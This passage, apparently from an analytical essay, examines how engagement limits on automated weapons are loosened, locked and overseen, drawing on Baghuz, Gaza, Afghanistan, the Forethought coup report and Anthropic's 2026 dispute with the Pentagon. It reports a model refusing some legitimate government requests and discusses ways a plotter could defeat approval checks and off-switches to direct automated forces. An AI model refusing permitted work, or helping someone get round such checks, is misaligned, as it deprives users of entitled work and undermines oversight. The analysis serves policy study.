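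A strike near Baghuz on 18 March 2019 is the best documented and the most disputed. Philipps reports that US jets bombed a crowd sheltering by a river and killed about 80 people, most of them probably civilians. The U.S. Army's *Review of the Civilian Casualty Incident that Occurred on 18 March 2019* (2022) concluded that the strike was defensive. ISIS had counterattacked, the Syrian partner force had asked for help, and the US ground commander had repeatedly received confirmation that no civilians were in the area. The review found that he acted within defensive ROE authorised by the President and broke no law, but that reporting was late and incomplete. It rejected the newspaper's allegations about that day's strikes, but its summary does not assess the cell's other strikes.

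The casualty figures also depended on how the military classified the dead. Philipps says the military first identified 16 fighters and four civilians and left about 60 people unclassified. The later official figures were 52 enemy dead, 51 of them adult men, and again four civilians, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon investigation of 2019 Syrian strike concludes with no disciplinary action*. Human Rights Watch (2022) objected that the military had apparently counted every adult man as a combatant, whether or not he was fighting.

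If the Army is right, the strike at Baghuz was correctly labelled as defensive, which makes it a poor example of relabelling, but it rested on wrong information. The ground commander heard that there were no civilians, while according to Philipps, people in Qatar could see women and children on a drone's video. On the Army's account, software that checked for a hostile act before permitting a defensive attack would have found one.

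### Israeli orders after 7 October 2023

At 1 p.m. on 7 October 2023, hours after Hamas attacked Israel, a senior Israeli command gave mid-ranking officers wide authority to strike thousands of locations in Gaza. The New York Times reported this in December 2024 after interviewing more than 100 soldiers and officials, and Ynet summarises its findings. The officers could approve strikes that each put up to 20 civilians at risk. According to a Reuters summary in the Gulf Daily News, this meant they could attack ordinary fighters at home among relatives and neighbours, instead of waiting until the fighters were outside alone. The Israeli military denied the allegations, according to Ynet.

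If the report is accurate, the order delegated authority on a much larger scale than in 2015 and loosened several limits at once. The military also struck targets on less intelligence than in earlier conflicts, according to The Forward's *IDF loosened rules of engagement after Oct. 7, fueling high death toll*. It sometimes estimated the danger to civilians with a "crude statistical model", according to another Reuters summary, in Nukta.

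The effects of these changes can multiply. Suppose that a model counts only half the people in a building. A limit of 20 civilians then permits strikes that endanger 40, even if a lock holds the limit at exactly 20. The lock would also have accepted the order of 7 October, because the people who gave it were entitled to do so.

Airwars' *Israel Loosened Its Rules to Bomb Hamas Fighters, Killing Many More Civilians* reports that the newspaper cited 136 strikes, each of which killed at least 15 people, as evidence of harm. Airwars, the monitoring group that documented the strikes, presents the figure as showing the effect of the new policy. Together, the strikes killed at least 2,040 people, possibly including fighters. But Israel was also dropping far more bombs than in its previous campaigns, so some of the increase in deaths would probably have occurred under the old limits.

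### Drift over northern Iraq

On 14 April 1994, two US Air Force F-15s patrolling the no-fly zone over northern Iraq shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters, killing all 26 people on board. The pilots had mistaken the helicopters for Iraqi ones. The crew of a US radar aircraft was supposed to track friendly flights in the area but did not prevent the attack.

Scott Snook, an Army officer who studied organisations, examined the case in *Friendly Fire* (2000). According to general accounts of the book, he found that each group had adapted the written procedures to suit its daily work, and that each change seemed sensible to the people who made it. The helicopter crews, for example, did not switch to the zone's identification code when they entered it, so they gave the wrong reply to one of the fighters' electronic challenges. They also used a different radio frequency from the fighters.

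These habits caused no visible trouble for a long time because the groups seldom depended closely on one another. But each group assumed that the others still followed the original procedures. Snook called the groups' departure from those procedures "practical drift".

No commander had loosened the ROE, so a lock enforcing them would have had no unauthorised change to stop. A check that blocked fire at any aircraft giving the correct code would also have failed, because the helicopters gave the wrong code.

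Drift can also develop in how people use a lock. A crew might leave the commander's card in the reader all day because fetching it wastes time. A tired duty officer might start approving every request that comes in after midnight. The setting would still be locked, and an inspector who checked only its value would find nothing wrong.

The same thing can happen to a label. Members of Talon Anvil stayed for about three months at a time, and Philipps heard that bad strikes sometimes came in clusters when a new team arrived. If an outgoing team teaches its replacements to call every strike defensive, the new team may not realise it is stretching a rule.

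### The case for loosening

Delay was the main complaint in the war against ISIS. In 2015 an anonymous American pilot said that he "cannot get authority" to attack without excessive proof that no civilians would be in danger. The Intercept (2015) criticised the newspaper article that quoted him because it mentioned only the two civilian deaths that the US government had admitted, when the bombing had probably killed many hundreds.

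A longer war also kills people. The Mitchell Institute (2021), an airpower think tank, argues that the United States prolonged the campaign by up to two years or more. It mainly blames a strategy borrowed from counterinsurgency, which sought to win over the population instead of hitting ISIS as hard as possible in Syria from the start. Faster approvals would not have changed that strategy, and there is no way to test the two-year estimate.

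Philipps, whose reporting did most to expose Talon Anvil, raises a similar question. ISIS was a brutal occupier, and he asks whether more people would have suffered overall if a more careful air campaign had taken eight years instead of four.

The answer depends on three quantities. Let *s* be the number of civilians that strikes kill each year under strict rules, *o* the number that the occupation kills each year, and *k* the factor by which looser rules multiply *s*. Four years under loose rules cost fewer lives than eight under strict ones if:

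4(*ks* + *o*) < 8(*s* + *o*), which means *k* < 2 + *o*/*s*

Suppose the occupation kills twice as many people as the strikes do under strict rules. The looser rules then save lives overall as long as they increase deaths from strikes less than fourfold. But if they shorten the war only from five years to four, they save lives only if deaths from strikes increase by a factor of less than 1.75. The argument for loosening therefore depends heavily on how much sooner the war would end, which is the hardest of these quantities to estimate.

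Advocates of delegation also argue that the person closest to the fighting knows most about it. Ramos (2026), in *We Shot the Wrong People*, describes a case in which that person was wrong. In August 2009 he led a US Army Ranger platoon in the mountains of eastern Afghanistan. Radio intercepts, his snipers and his machine-gun team all indicated that the enemy was in the same place, so he authorised his men to fire. They hit the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded. Ramos immediately told his commander that he had made the decision and was responsible for it. He thinks AI that flagged contradictions might have helped, but he opposes letting it make the decision.

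A commander can also leave the decision to local units and attach conditions to it. Just Security's *Changes to Rules of Engagement Approval Levels and Civilian Casualties* suggests that, instead of retaining approval for attacks on buildings, a senior commander could require units to check a building with infrared sensors or watch it continuously for 48 hours. Such conditions would suit software, which could check that the 48 hours had passed, but they would not help a unit under fire from the building.

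### "Courageous restraint" in Afghanistan

Afghanistan provides some of the best evidence on tightening. On 2 July 2009 General Stanley McChrystal, who commanded the NATO-led force there, told leaders in a tactical directive to limit air strikes and other heavy fire near homes. He accepted that this would put his own troops at more risk, but thought that killing civilians would turn the population against them. The policy became known as "courageous restraint".

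*Limiting Civilian Casualties as Part of a Winning Strategy* (Felter and Shapiro, 2017) compared civilian casualties with the amount of fighting. The force killed or wounded about 40 civilians for every 1,000 combat incidents before the directive and about 20 afterwards. In the following year, casualties attributed to US, NATO and Afghan government forces fell by 28 per cent, and deaths from air attacks fell by more than a third. Felter had led the team that advised the force on counterinsurgency, so he is not a neutral observer.

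There are two reasons to be careful with the halved rate. Fighting increased that summer, and if many of the extra incidents were small, the rate per incident could have fallen without much change in how troops behaved. The study also dates the improvement from late May, when the command began to stress civilian casualties, more than a month before the written directive. Practice apparently changed before the rule did. This suggests that a commander may be able to encourage restraint without a new rule, but also that a change of tone at the top could loosen practice while every rule stays the same.

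The policy may also have had military benefits. Members of Felter's team found that civilian deaths caused by the force led to more attacks on it for 14 weeks. In Iraq, a typical incident in which coalition forces harmed civilians led to about two extra attacks in a district over the next two weeks and about 1.6 fewer tips from the public across the province in the following week.

Troops still resented the restrictions, and some had good reason to. Felter and Shapiro describe a Ranger platoon that came under fire from a building with thick walls. One Ranger was seriously wounded. The platoon's own weapons could not stop the fire, so it asked for a missile from a supporting helicopter. The request was refused, and the platoon had to withdraw.

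The restrictions also protected the Taliban, who caused most civilian casualties (about 150 per 1,000 incidents). Felter and Shapiro think this protection probably contributed to a rise in total civilian deaths that year. Their figures give this only limited support, because the number of civilians insurgents harmed per incident stayed roughly constant.

General David Petraeus revised the directive after taking command in July 2010. He gave protecting troops and protecting civilians equal moral weight, stressed that nobody would lose the right to defend themselves, and barred lower commanders from adding restrictions.

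That last rule addresses a problem that software could easily make worse. Suppose that theatre command bans heavy weapons within 500 metres of a home, and that each of the three echelons below it adds 20 per cent to be safe. The distance grows to 600, 720 and then 864 metres, although nobody decided that it should be 864. If every echelon could tighten the setting freely, the software would enforce the full 864 metres. Petraeus's rule prevents this, much as the minimum radius protected the field hospital.

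Felter and Shapiro do not claim that restraint is always beneficial. Tips from the public mattered in Afghanistan but may matter much less in a war between two regular armies.

### Pressure to loosen in 2026

US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has attacked what he calls "stupid rules of engagement" and advocated "maximum lethality". He has also overseen the dismantling of work to reduce civilian harm, according to Common Dreams' *As Hegseth Touts Autonomous Warfare Command, Human Rights Expert Pushes Civilian Protections*. He told a House hearing on the 2027 budget that the military would soon have a command dedicated to autonomous warfare. Common Dreams is a progressive outlet that clearly opposes him.

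Hegseth's remarks show what he wants, but they do not identify any authority that moved from one level of command to another. ROE for a current war are normally secret, so any such orders may stay hidden for years. The experience of 2009 suggests that units may respond to a leader's emphasis before they receive a new rule, so his remarks alone could affect practice. No published data show whether they have.

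A revision of the US joint targeting doctrine is more specific. The Pentagon approved it without announcement in April 2026, and Bloomberg described its contents that June in a report that NDTV republished. The doctrine contrasts current systems, in which a person initiates each action, with future "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". For the imagined loitering munition, this would change the human-confirmation setting from requiring a person's approval for an attack to allowing a person to stop one. The doctrine also says the speed of future warfare "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems".

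The doctrine describes a possible future and does not permit any unit to change a setting. It also warns against relying too heavily on AI without human oversight, adds material on reducing civilian harm, and keeps commanders responsible for following the ROE. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a person is always involved in critical decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself. US policy on autonomous weapons still applies. The revision is better evidence of pressure to loosen engagement authorities than of actual loosening. The reason it gives is speed, which is much the same reason approvals were moved down the chain of command in 2015.

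The war with Iran has so far added little firm evidence. US warships were firing missiles in the campaign by 28 February 2026, as a photograph in Military Times shows. A strike on an elementary school beside a naval base in the Iranian city of Minab killed an estimated 120 children, according to Bloomberg. Common Dreams puts the total at 155 children and staff. The Pentagon announced an investigation.

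Common Dreams mentions the strike while discussing AI and the pursuit of lethality, but cites no finding that either caused it. Bloomberg reports that it is unclear whether the new doctrine reflects lessons from the war. Until an investigation establishes the cause, the strike should not count as evidence about loosened ROE, weapon settings or AI. The same applies to the friendly-fire losses in Kuwait.

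### What changes when the authority is a software setting

A new permission for human soldiers spreads slowly and unevenly. Some units miss the message, and others remain cautious out of habit. People can also object. According to Philipps, some pilots refused to drop bombs for Talon Anvil because they thought the risk to civilians was unreasonable, and intelligence analysts in the United States argued with the cell over a secure phone.

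Software offers no such friction. A theatre command with 20 counter-drone batteries of 40 interceptors each could loosen the limits on 800 weapons with a single file. That is very useful if the old limit was getting people killed, but a mistaken new limit would reach all 800 weapons before anyone saw the first bad result. Headquarters could reduce the risk by sending a looser limit to one or two batteries first, unless the threat is too urgent to wait. A tighter limit could go to every battery immediately, provided it left none of them undefended.

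A loosened setting can also outlast its reason. Suppose a battery's radius is increased from 3 km to 4 km because the enemy has started using a new type of drone, and the enemy stops using it two weeks later. Nothing on the weapon prompts anyone to restore the 3 km limit. A crew that arrives the following month sees "4 km" and reasonably takes it for the normal value. The screen should therefore show the standing limit beside the temporary one, with the date of the change, and each new crew should have to acknowledge any difference.

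Software can record every change and every attack automatically. The Karama strike left no trace in the official record of civilian deaths, even though the team reported casualties at the time. A log on the weapon would at least preserve the time, the place, the settings and the label the crew had chosen. People would still have to decide who the dead were, and the units that ordered strikes in Syria often made that assessment themselves, so someone outside the unit should hold a copy of the log and count the civilian deaths.

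False labels need a different safeguard. If pressing a button marked "self-defence" opened the settings, a crew under pressure would soon press it routinely, just as Talon Anvil routinely used the phrase. The software could instead require facts that its sensors can check, such as an approaching object that will reach the crew within 30 seconds. A silent building in Karama would fail that test. A claim to be defending a partner force is harder to check, because the threat may be visible only to the partner, and the software would then depend on a radio report.

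### Expiry dates, reasons and counts

An expiry date prevents a looser setting from staying in force through forgetfulness, because somebody has to act to keep it. It protects much less against routine renewal. If a brigade grants a battery a 4 km limit for one night and renews it on each of the next 29, the battery has the looser limit for a month, although nobody considered whether a month was wise.

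One answer is to limit the number of renewals. The brigade might approve up to five nights in any 30, after which the request would go to theatre command, which would have to refuse it or openly change the standing limit. Five is arbitrary, and a busy headquarters might approve the sixth night without reading the request. The renewal screen could make that less likely by showing what the extra range had achieved. The permission can probably lapse if the battery attacked nothing between 3 km and 4 km in the last five nights, but if it stopped six hostile drones there, the standing limit is probably too tight.

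A stated reason for loosening a limit is useful when it describes a condition that can end. "Operational need" doesn't describe one, and hospital staff who overrode access controls often entered similar stock phrases. If the reason is "New drones release smaller ones at 3.5 km, and our jammers arrive on Friday", the brigade can check on Saturday whether the jammers have arrived. The software could prompt this check and tighten the limit if the brigade confirms that they have.

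A reason can be false as well as vague, so the software should store the sensor record with it. Reviewers could then check a random sample of reasons against those records. They should check most carefully soon after a new crew arrives, because Philipps heard that bad strikes clustered then.

Counting requests shows where units are pressing against a limit, but a fall in requests is not always good news. Talon Anvil reportedly began calling its strikes self-defence because the proper route produced too many refusals. The following invented figures show how the same thing might look for the counter-drone battery:

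| | March | April |
|---|---|---|
| Requests for a looser setting | 40 | 12 |
| Requests that the brigade refused | 30 | 8 |
| Attacks under the self-defence exception | 6 | 41 |
| All attacks | 100 | 104 |

The third row suggests that the crew has stopped asking and started using the exception. A brigade that counted only requests would conclude that the pressure had eased. The change could have an innocent explanation if the enemy began aiming at the crew itself in April, which the sensor records would confirm or rule out. Either way, the brigade needs to see requests and uses of the exception counted on the same page. It should also avoid punishing units merely for asking often, or they will learn to use the exception instead.

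The brigade should also record what happened after each refusal. If 25 of the 30 objects in March's refused requests were hostile drones, and four of them hit the depot, that would be a strong argument for a looser limit. If 25 were friendly, the lock was working as intended. Without such records, a commander hears from crews about the targets they missed, but may not learn about wrongful deaths until a newspaper reports them years later.

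Even basic data on strikes have been hard to assemble. RAND recommended that the US military keep its strike data and its records of civilian harm in a single programme, according to Military Times' *Pentagon policies don't do enough to prevent harm to civilians* (2022). Records of refused requests would belong there too, so that whoever reviews a limit can see what it prevented as well as its drawbacks.

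## Who controls the settings at the top?

A brigade can step in when one of its batteries overuses the self-defence exception, and theatre command can refuse a brigade that renews the same permission every night. Nobody is placed to do this to the person at the top of the chain. That leads to an objection with four premises:

1. Locks arranged by rank restrain subordinates.
2. The highest holder has no superior who can refuse a change.
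3. With human forces, an unlawful order still needs many people to carry it out, and some of them may refuse.
4. With automated forces, one authorised change may be enough.

If all four are true, locks would make a force more obedient to its leader, including a leader who wanted to use it against political opponents. Forethought's research report *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) makes a closely related argument about military AI in general, but applying it to engagement settings is an inference.

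### Is the highest holder really unrestrained?

If every echelon has to allow an engagement, theatre command alone cannot loosen a battery's settings beyond the brigade's limits. Lower commanders therefore have a kind of veto, which is missing from the first two premises.

The brigade's veto is fragile because theatre command can order the brigade to raise its limit, replace a brigade commander who refuses, or forbid lower echelons to add restrictions, as Petraeus did in Afghanistan for good reasons. Software adds a less visible method, editing the weapon's list of whose keys may change which limits. A technician with access to that list may therefore have final control over the limits, even without formal authority over them.

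In the United States, the President and the Secretary of Defense also answer to Congress and the courts. But Congress and the courts usually act after the event, and they may not know about a change to secret settings.

### Soldiers who refuse

Forethought argues that mature democracies rarely have military coups because soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too. A plotter has to persuade people, and each attempt risks exposure.

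This protection has often failed. The same report counts more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010, long before armies could be automated. Some needed only a few battalions, because the plotters kept other forces from intervening. In Syria, some pilots refused to bomb for Talon Anvil, yet the cell's strikes continued for years.

Refusing an order also depends on knowing what it is. A pilot can look at the target, but a mechanic who loads an interceptor can't know what settings it will be given later. People may therefore be essential to a weapon without being any check on its use.

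### How much can one change do?

A change of settings on the weapons discussed here still relies heavily on people, who drive the launchers into place, load them, repair the sensors and switch on automatic mode. Forethought accepts that its scenarios require AI far more capable than today's, including machines that can fully replace soldiers.

If every crew in the theatre command refused to reload after an unlawful change to the settings, its 20 counter-drone batteries, with 40 interceptors each, could fire at most 800 shots. Crews who noticed in time could prevent most of those by cutting the power. But refusing to reload cannot stop the first attack by a weapon that is already loaded and in automatic mode.

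The danger also depends on the type of weapon. Short-range interceptors around a depot would be little use for seizing a capital. Loitering munitions would be more dangerous because a crew can launch them without seeing the eventual target. The fourth premise is therefore only partly true today, but it will become truer as armies buy weapons that stay ready for longer with fewer people nearby.

### Forethought's proposals for military systems

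Forethought gives three reasons why an army might build weapons that obey a single person, even though armies understand the value of a sound command structure. A head of state who is formally commander-in-chief has a respectable argument for demanding obedience. It is hard to specify when a machine should refuse an order, particularly in a constitutional crisis where different authorities disagree about what is legal. And in a war, leaders may accept a badly designed system because they fear having none.

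The report mainly proposes that no individual should control enough military AI to stage a coup, and it suggests two ways to arrange this. One keeps the existing hierarchy and gives each junior officer a small group of weapons, so that a general can use a large force only through human subordinates. The other lets a large group of weapons act together but requires several people to approve its orders. Bigger changes of objective would need more approvers, and possibly a court could veto unlawful orders.

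The first arrangement works only if most officers would refuse. Suppose a plotter needs any five of 20 batteries, and each captain decides independently. If each captain has a 5 per cent chance of agreeing, the plotter has about a 0.3 per cent chance of getting at least five. If each has a 20 per cent chance, the plotter's chance rises to 37 per cent. Real captains would also watch one another. Forethought notes that coups often succeed by appearing inevitable, so the first few defections could bring many more.

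Other proposals are that the machines should refuse unlawful orders and that several independent groups should test them in a wide range of scenarios before deployment. More tentatively, Forethought suggests that fully autonomous weapons should never fire on a country's own citizens, which would leave any domestic insurrection to human troops. A lock could enforce part of this by preventing the weapons from firing within a boundary on a map, but a person's location does not show whether they are a citizen or an invader.

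Forethought also wants a remote off-switch that people control and that does not depend on the AI's judgement. The holder of that switch would become another person with top-level control over the weapons. Tightening settings at the wrong moment can help a coup as much as loosening them, because a plotter with access to the switch could shut down the weapons defending parliament while leaving the crews under their own command armed.

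According to the report, it is uncertain which rules would work, and a determined leader could remove many of them. It argues that the rules would still help, because some leaders would seize power only if doing so were easy.

### Elected leaders and slow approvals

The most serious reply is that civilian control requires that elected leaders can direct the armed forces. If a general or a judge can block a president's lawful order, an unelected person gains power over an elected one. A general's veto is especially awkward because civilian control exists partly to prevent the military from obstructing a civilian government.

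This appeal to civilian control is stronger against some vetoes than others. It is weak against a rule requiring a legislature's consent, because legislators already limit what presidents may do with the armed forces and the decision would stay with elected people. It is weaker still where the order is unlawful, because civilian control has never included a right to have such orders obeyed. The hard cases are orders whose lawfulness is disputed.

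Extra approvals can also delay lawful defence. The depot has less than a minute to stop a fast drone, and an attack that kills one approver might leave nobody able to give the second approval. An army could reduce this problem by requiring a second approval only for exceptional changes, such as adding people to the permitted target types or allowing attacks inside its own country. A crew rarely needs either change within a minute, but it would if, for instance, an enemy launched drones from trucks hidden inside the country.

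### Four possible checks

No check in the table is beyond the reach of everyone.

| Check | Who could still defeat or change it |
|---|---|
| Two people must approve | The two acting together, or whoever appoints the second |
| A legal officer can refuse | Whoever can replace the officer or supply false facts |
| A statute fixes the limit | The legislature, by repeal, or officials who conceal a breach |
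| Nobody may loosen the setting during an operation | Whoever sets it beforehand, declares the operation over, or can replace the software |

Two-person approval helps guard against a sudden impulse or a stolen card. Its value at the top depends on who can dismiss the second person. A defence secretary whom the president can dismiss immediately is a weak check on the president. A senior legislator from another party is a stronger check but may be harder to reach.

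Military lawyers generally advise commanders, who make the decisions. A lock that required a lawyer's signature would let the lawyer veto the commander's decision, and the lawyer would then share responsibility for the attacks that signature allowed. The lawyer would also rely on the same reports as everyone else, and one given the same assurances as the ground commander at Baghuz might well have approved that strike.

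A statute is harder to remove quietly. The Pentagon board that can waive internal requirements cannot waive those set by law. Statutes suit broad prohibitions much better than values that change with the battlefield, such as a 3 km radius. Someone must also enforce them, and courts can take months.

Fixing a setting for a whole operation is the strictest option and in some ways the simplest, because nobody has to be on call to approve changes. But if the setting turns out to be wrong, soldiers may die because it can't be changed, even when everyone knows the remedy. This option should probably apply only to a few limits that no foreseeable emergency would justify loosening. For other settings, a compulsory delay of perhaps two days before a signed change takes effect would give officials time to object. Forces under surprise attack couldn't wait that long, so the ordinary defensive settings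 would have to be exempt from the delay.

### When the supplier says no

A supplier is outside the chain of command, so a general cannot simply order it to remove a limit. In 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude language models, tested how far that independence lets a supplier keep its limits in place.

According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The company's usage policy for Pentagon work permitted offensive cyber operations and analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

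In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to replace its restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses". The company agreed to drop most of them but kept those two. On 9 January 2026 Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services.

Anthropic's chief executive gave the company's reasons on 26 February in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026). He accepted that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions, and thought fully autonomous weapons might one day be critical to national defence. But he argued that current frontier models were not reliable enough to power them, and wrote that the department had not accepted the company's offer of joint research to improve reliability. He was also concerned that AI could be used for surveillance by combining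 legally purchased scraps of data into a detailed picture of anyone's life.

The Pentagon objected mainly to the supplier having a say. At a meeting on 24 February, Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said that other vendors "would never hold any veto power" over the department. According to the German broadcaster DW, Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell wrote that the military did not want AI for autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. By his account, the two sides disagreed less about present plans than about who could change them later. The targeting doctrine approved in April acknowledges that future warfare may require complete autonomy, which suggests that this disagreement could matter in practice.

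Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. Otherwise he would designate it a supply chain risk, or might invoke the Defense Production Act to force it to provide its services without the restrictions. The company refused. That afternoon President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its technology, writing that the commander-in-chief decides how the military fights. Hegseth then announced the designation.

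### What the courts decided

A supply-chain-risk designation lets the government exclude a company from defence contracts because its products might expose the military to spying or sabotage. The Pentagon designated Anthropic under two laws, so Anthropic brought two cases, which have so far had opposite results.

In California, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the first designation on 26 March and ruled against it on 27 August. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its criticism and had given the company no chance to respond beforehand. The government had argued that Anthropic might have backdoor access to models in national security systems, but the record showed that it had none. Lin accepted that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

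The other case went to the federal appeals court in Washington, which in April declined to suspend the designation and on 25 September upheld it by two votes to one. According to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the majority did not doubt the company's "noble intentions", but thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic would design Claude to refuse work that the department considered authorised. The ruling lets the Pentagon remove Claude and bar contractors from using Anthropic's products in their work for the department, but it does not exclude the company from the rest of the federal government.

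On 13 October, Anthropic asked all the court's judges to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse still thought a rehearing was likely because the full court had reversed decisions favouring the executive in three earlier cases (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*).

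The Pentagon cancelled its contracts with Anthropic and began removing Claude, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight* cites a Washington Post report from March that the military was still using Claude to support its bombing of Iran. Human Rights Watch notes that OpenAI, a competitor, accepted "any lawful use" soon after the designation.

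The episode only partly supports Forethought's claim that governments cannot unilaterally alter a supplier's terms, because the Pentagon could not rewrite Anthropic's terms but could replace Anthropic. A supplier's refusal is a stronger check if its product is hard to replace or if its competitors refuse too. Buying military AI from several companies, as Forethought advises, therefore makes an open refusal easier to ignore, even though it makes a supplier's hidden sabotage less dangerous.

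There are good reasons to be wary of letting suppliers lock these settings. A supplier's chief executive is unelected, and their judgement may change with the company's finances or owners. The supplier may also know very little about the operation.

### A contract term, a refusal and a lock

Accounts of the dispute often treat three kinds of limit as one. Imagine a language model that helps choose targets for loitering munitions, and a supplier that wants a person to approve each attack:

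- A contract term is the army's promise to have a person approve each attack. If the army breaks it, the munition still flies, and the supplier can complain or sue if it finds out.
- A model's refusal happens when the model declines a request because of its training. It may also decline legitimate requests, and a user may get round it by rewording the request or switching to another model.
- A technical lock is a check outside the model, such as a launcher that ignores every command to fire without a person's digital signature. Rewording cannot defeat it, but someone who can replace the launcher's software can.

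The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that Anthropic's limits on the Pentagon's use of its model were "purely contractual", and that the company could neither enforce them technically nor see directly how the Pentagon used the model. The version for national security users recorded risk scores, but Anthropic could not read them, and the monitoring could not intervene.

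Other accounts differ. Fortune's *Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei a liar with a god complex* (2026) reports that Anthropic enforced the limits by contract and through safeguards built into its models. The Washington judges also relied on Anthropic's admission that it encodes restrictions into Claude. The accounts may differ partly because Claude had different versions. In 2025 the commercial version refused some requests from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was not using the government version.

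Timing may explain the remaining difference between the California finding and the Washington ruling. The California finding mostly concerns a supplier's power to switch off a model after delivery, which it cannot do without access to the model. Even without access, the supplier can still train the next version to refuse more, and the Washington ruling mostly concerns that power. Testing each update before installing it would help protect an army against such a change.

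The dispute is evidence of how a government may respond when an outsider limits its choices. It is only indirect evidence about locks on a weapon's engagement settings, because none of the court findings above describes such a lock.

### When three officers share one attack

The remaining restraint is the prospect of having to answer for a bad attack. But locks divide decisions among several people, who may blame one another. Suppose a brigade commander allows loitering munitions to attack vehicles along a road for up to two hours. A captain selects the whole road and the full two hours. A lieutenant launches at 17:00, and at 18:30 a munition misidentifies a bus as a military truck and destroys it.

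In *Command Responsibility* (2021), Miller, a US Army lawyer writing in a personal capacity, argues that a commander's legal duty is to control the whole operation, not each shot. Commanders can be criminally liable for violations by their forces if they knew or should have known of them and failed to take necessary and reasonable measures. This applies at every level, including to senior civilian leaders. Miller thinks commanders must at least be able to limit when and where an autonomous weapon operates.

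Under this approach, investigators of the bus strike would ask each officer different questions. They would ask whether the brigade commander knew how often the software mistook civilian vehicles for military ones, and whether allowing two hours was reasonable at that error rate. They would ask why the captain chose the loosest values available. The brigade's permission would not be a complete defence for the captain, because permitting a setting does not mean recommending it. A captain who knew that buses used the road after 18:00 should have chosen one hour. The lieutenant might have had no reason to doubt the settings, but would also be responsible if buses were already visible on the screen at launch.

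Miller suggests that if the brigade had overstated the software's reliability, the higher commander could face discipline for failing to train subordinates properly. The captain could still be liable if the weapon's limitations should have been obvious, because commanders have a duty to seek out reasonably available information.

All three may have acted reasonably, and the software may have done something nobody could have foreseen. Some scholars see this as a loophole. Miller replies that the same is true of a satellite-guided bomb with an unexpected fault, and that the excuse works only once. After the first accident, commanders must investigate and act to prevent another. A senior headquarters with technical experts would probably have to do this, and would need to be able to find out why the software targeted the bus. Without an explanation, commanders might have to restrict the weapon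 severely or stop using it.

A log showing who set the limit, who chose the value and what each of them could see would make these questions much easier to answer, but it would still not be easy to hold the person with the highest permission responsible. In 2024 the US Supreme Court held that former presidents have at least presumptive immunity from prosecution for their official acts. A defence secretary has no such ruling, but has authority over the military investigators. If the Secretary had set the two-hour limit, somebody outside the Pentagon, such as a congressional committee, would therefore need a copy of the log.
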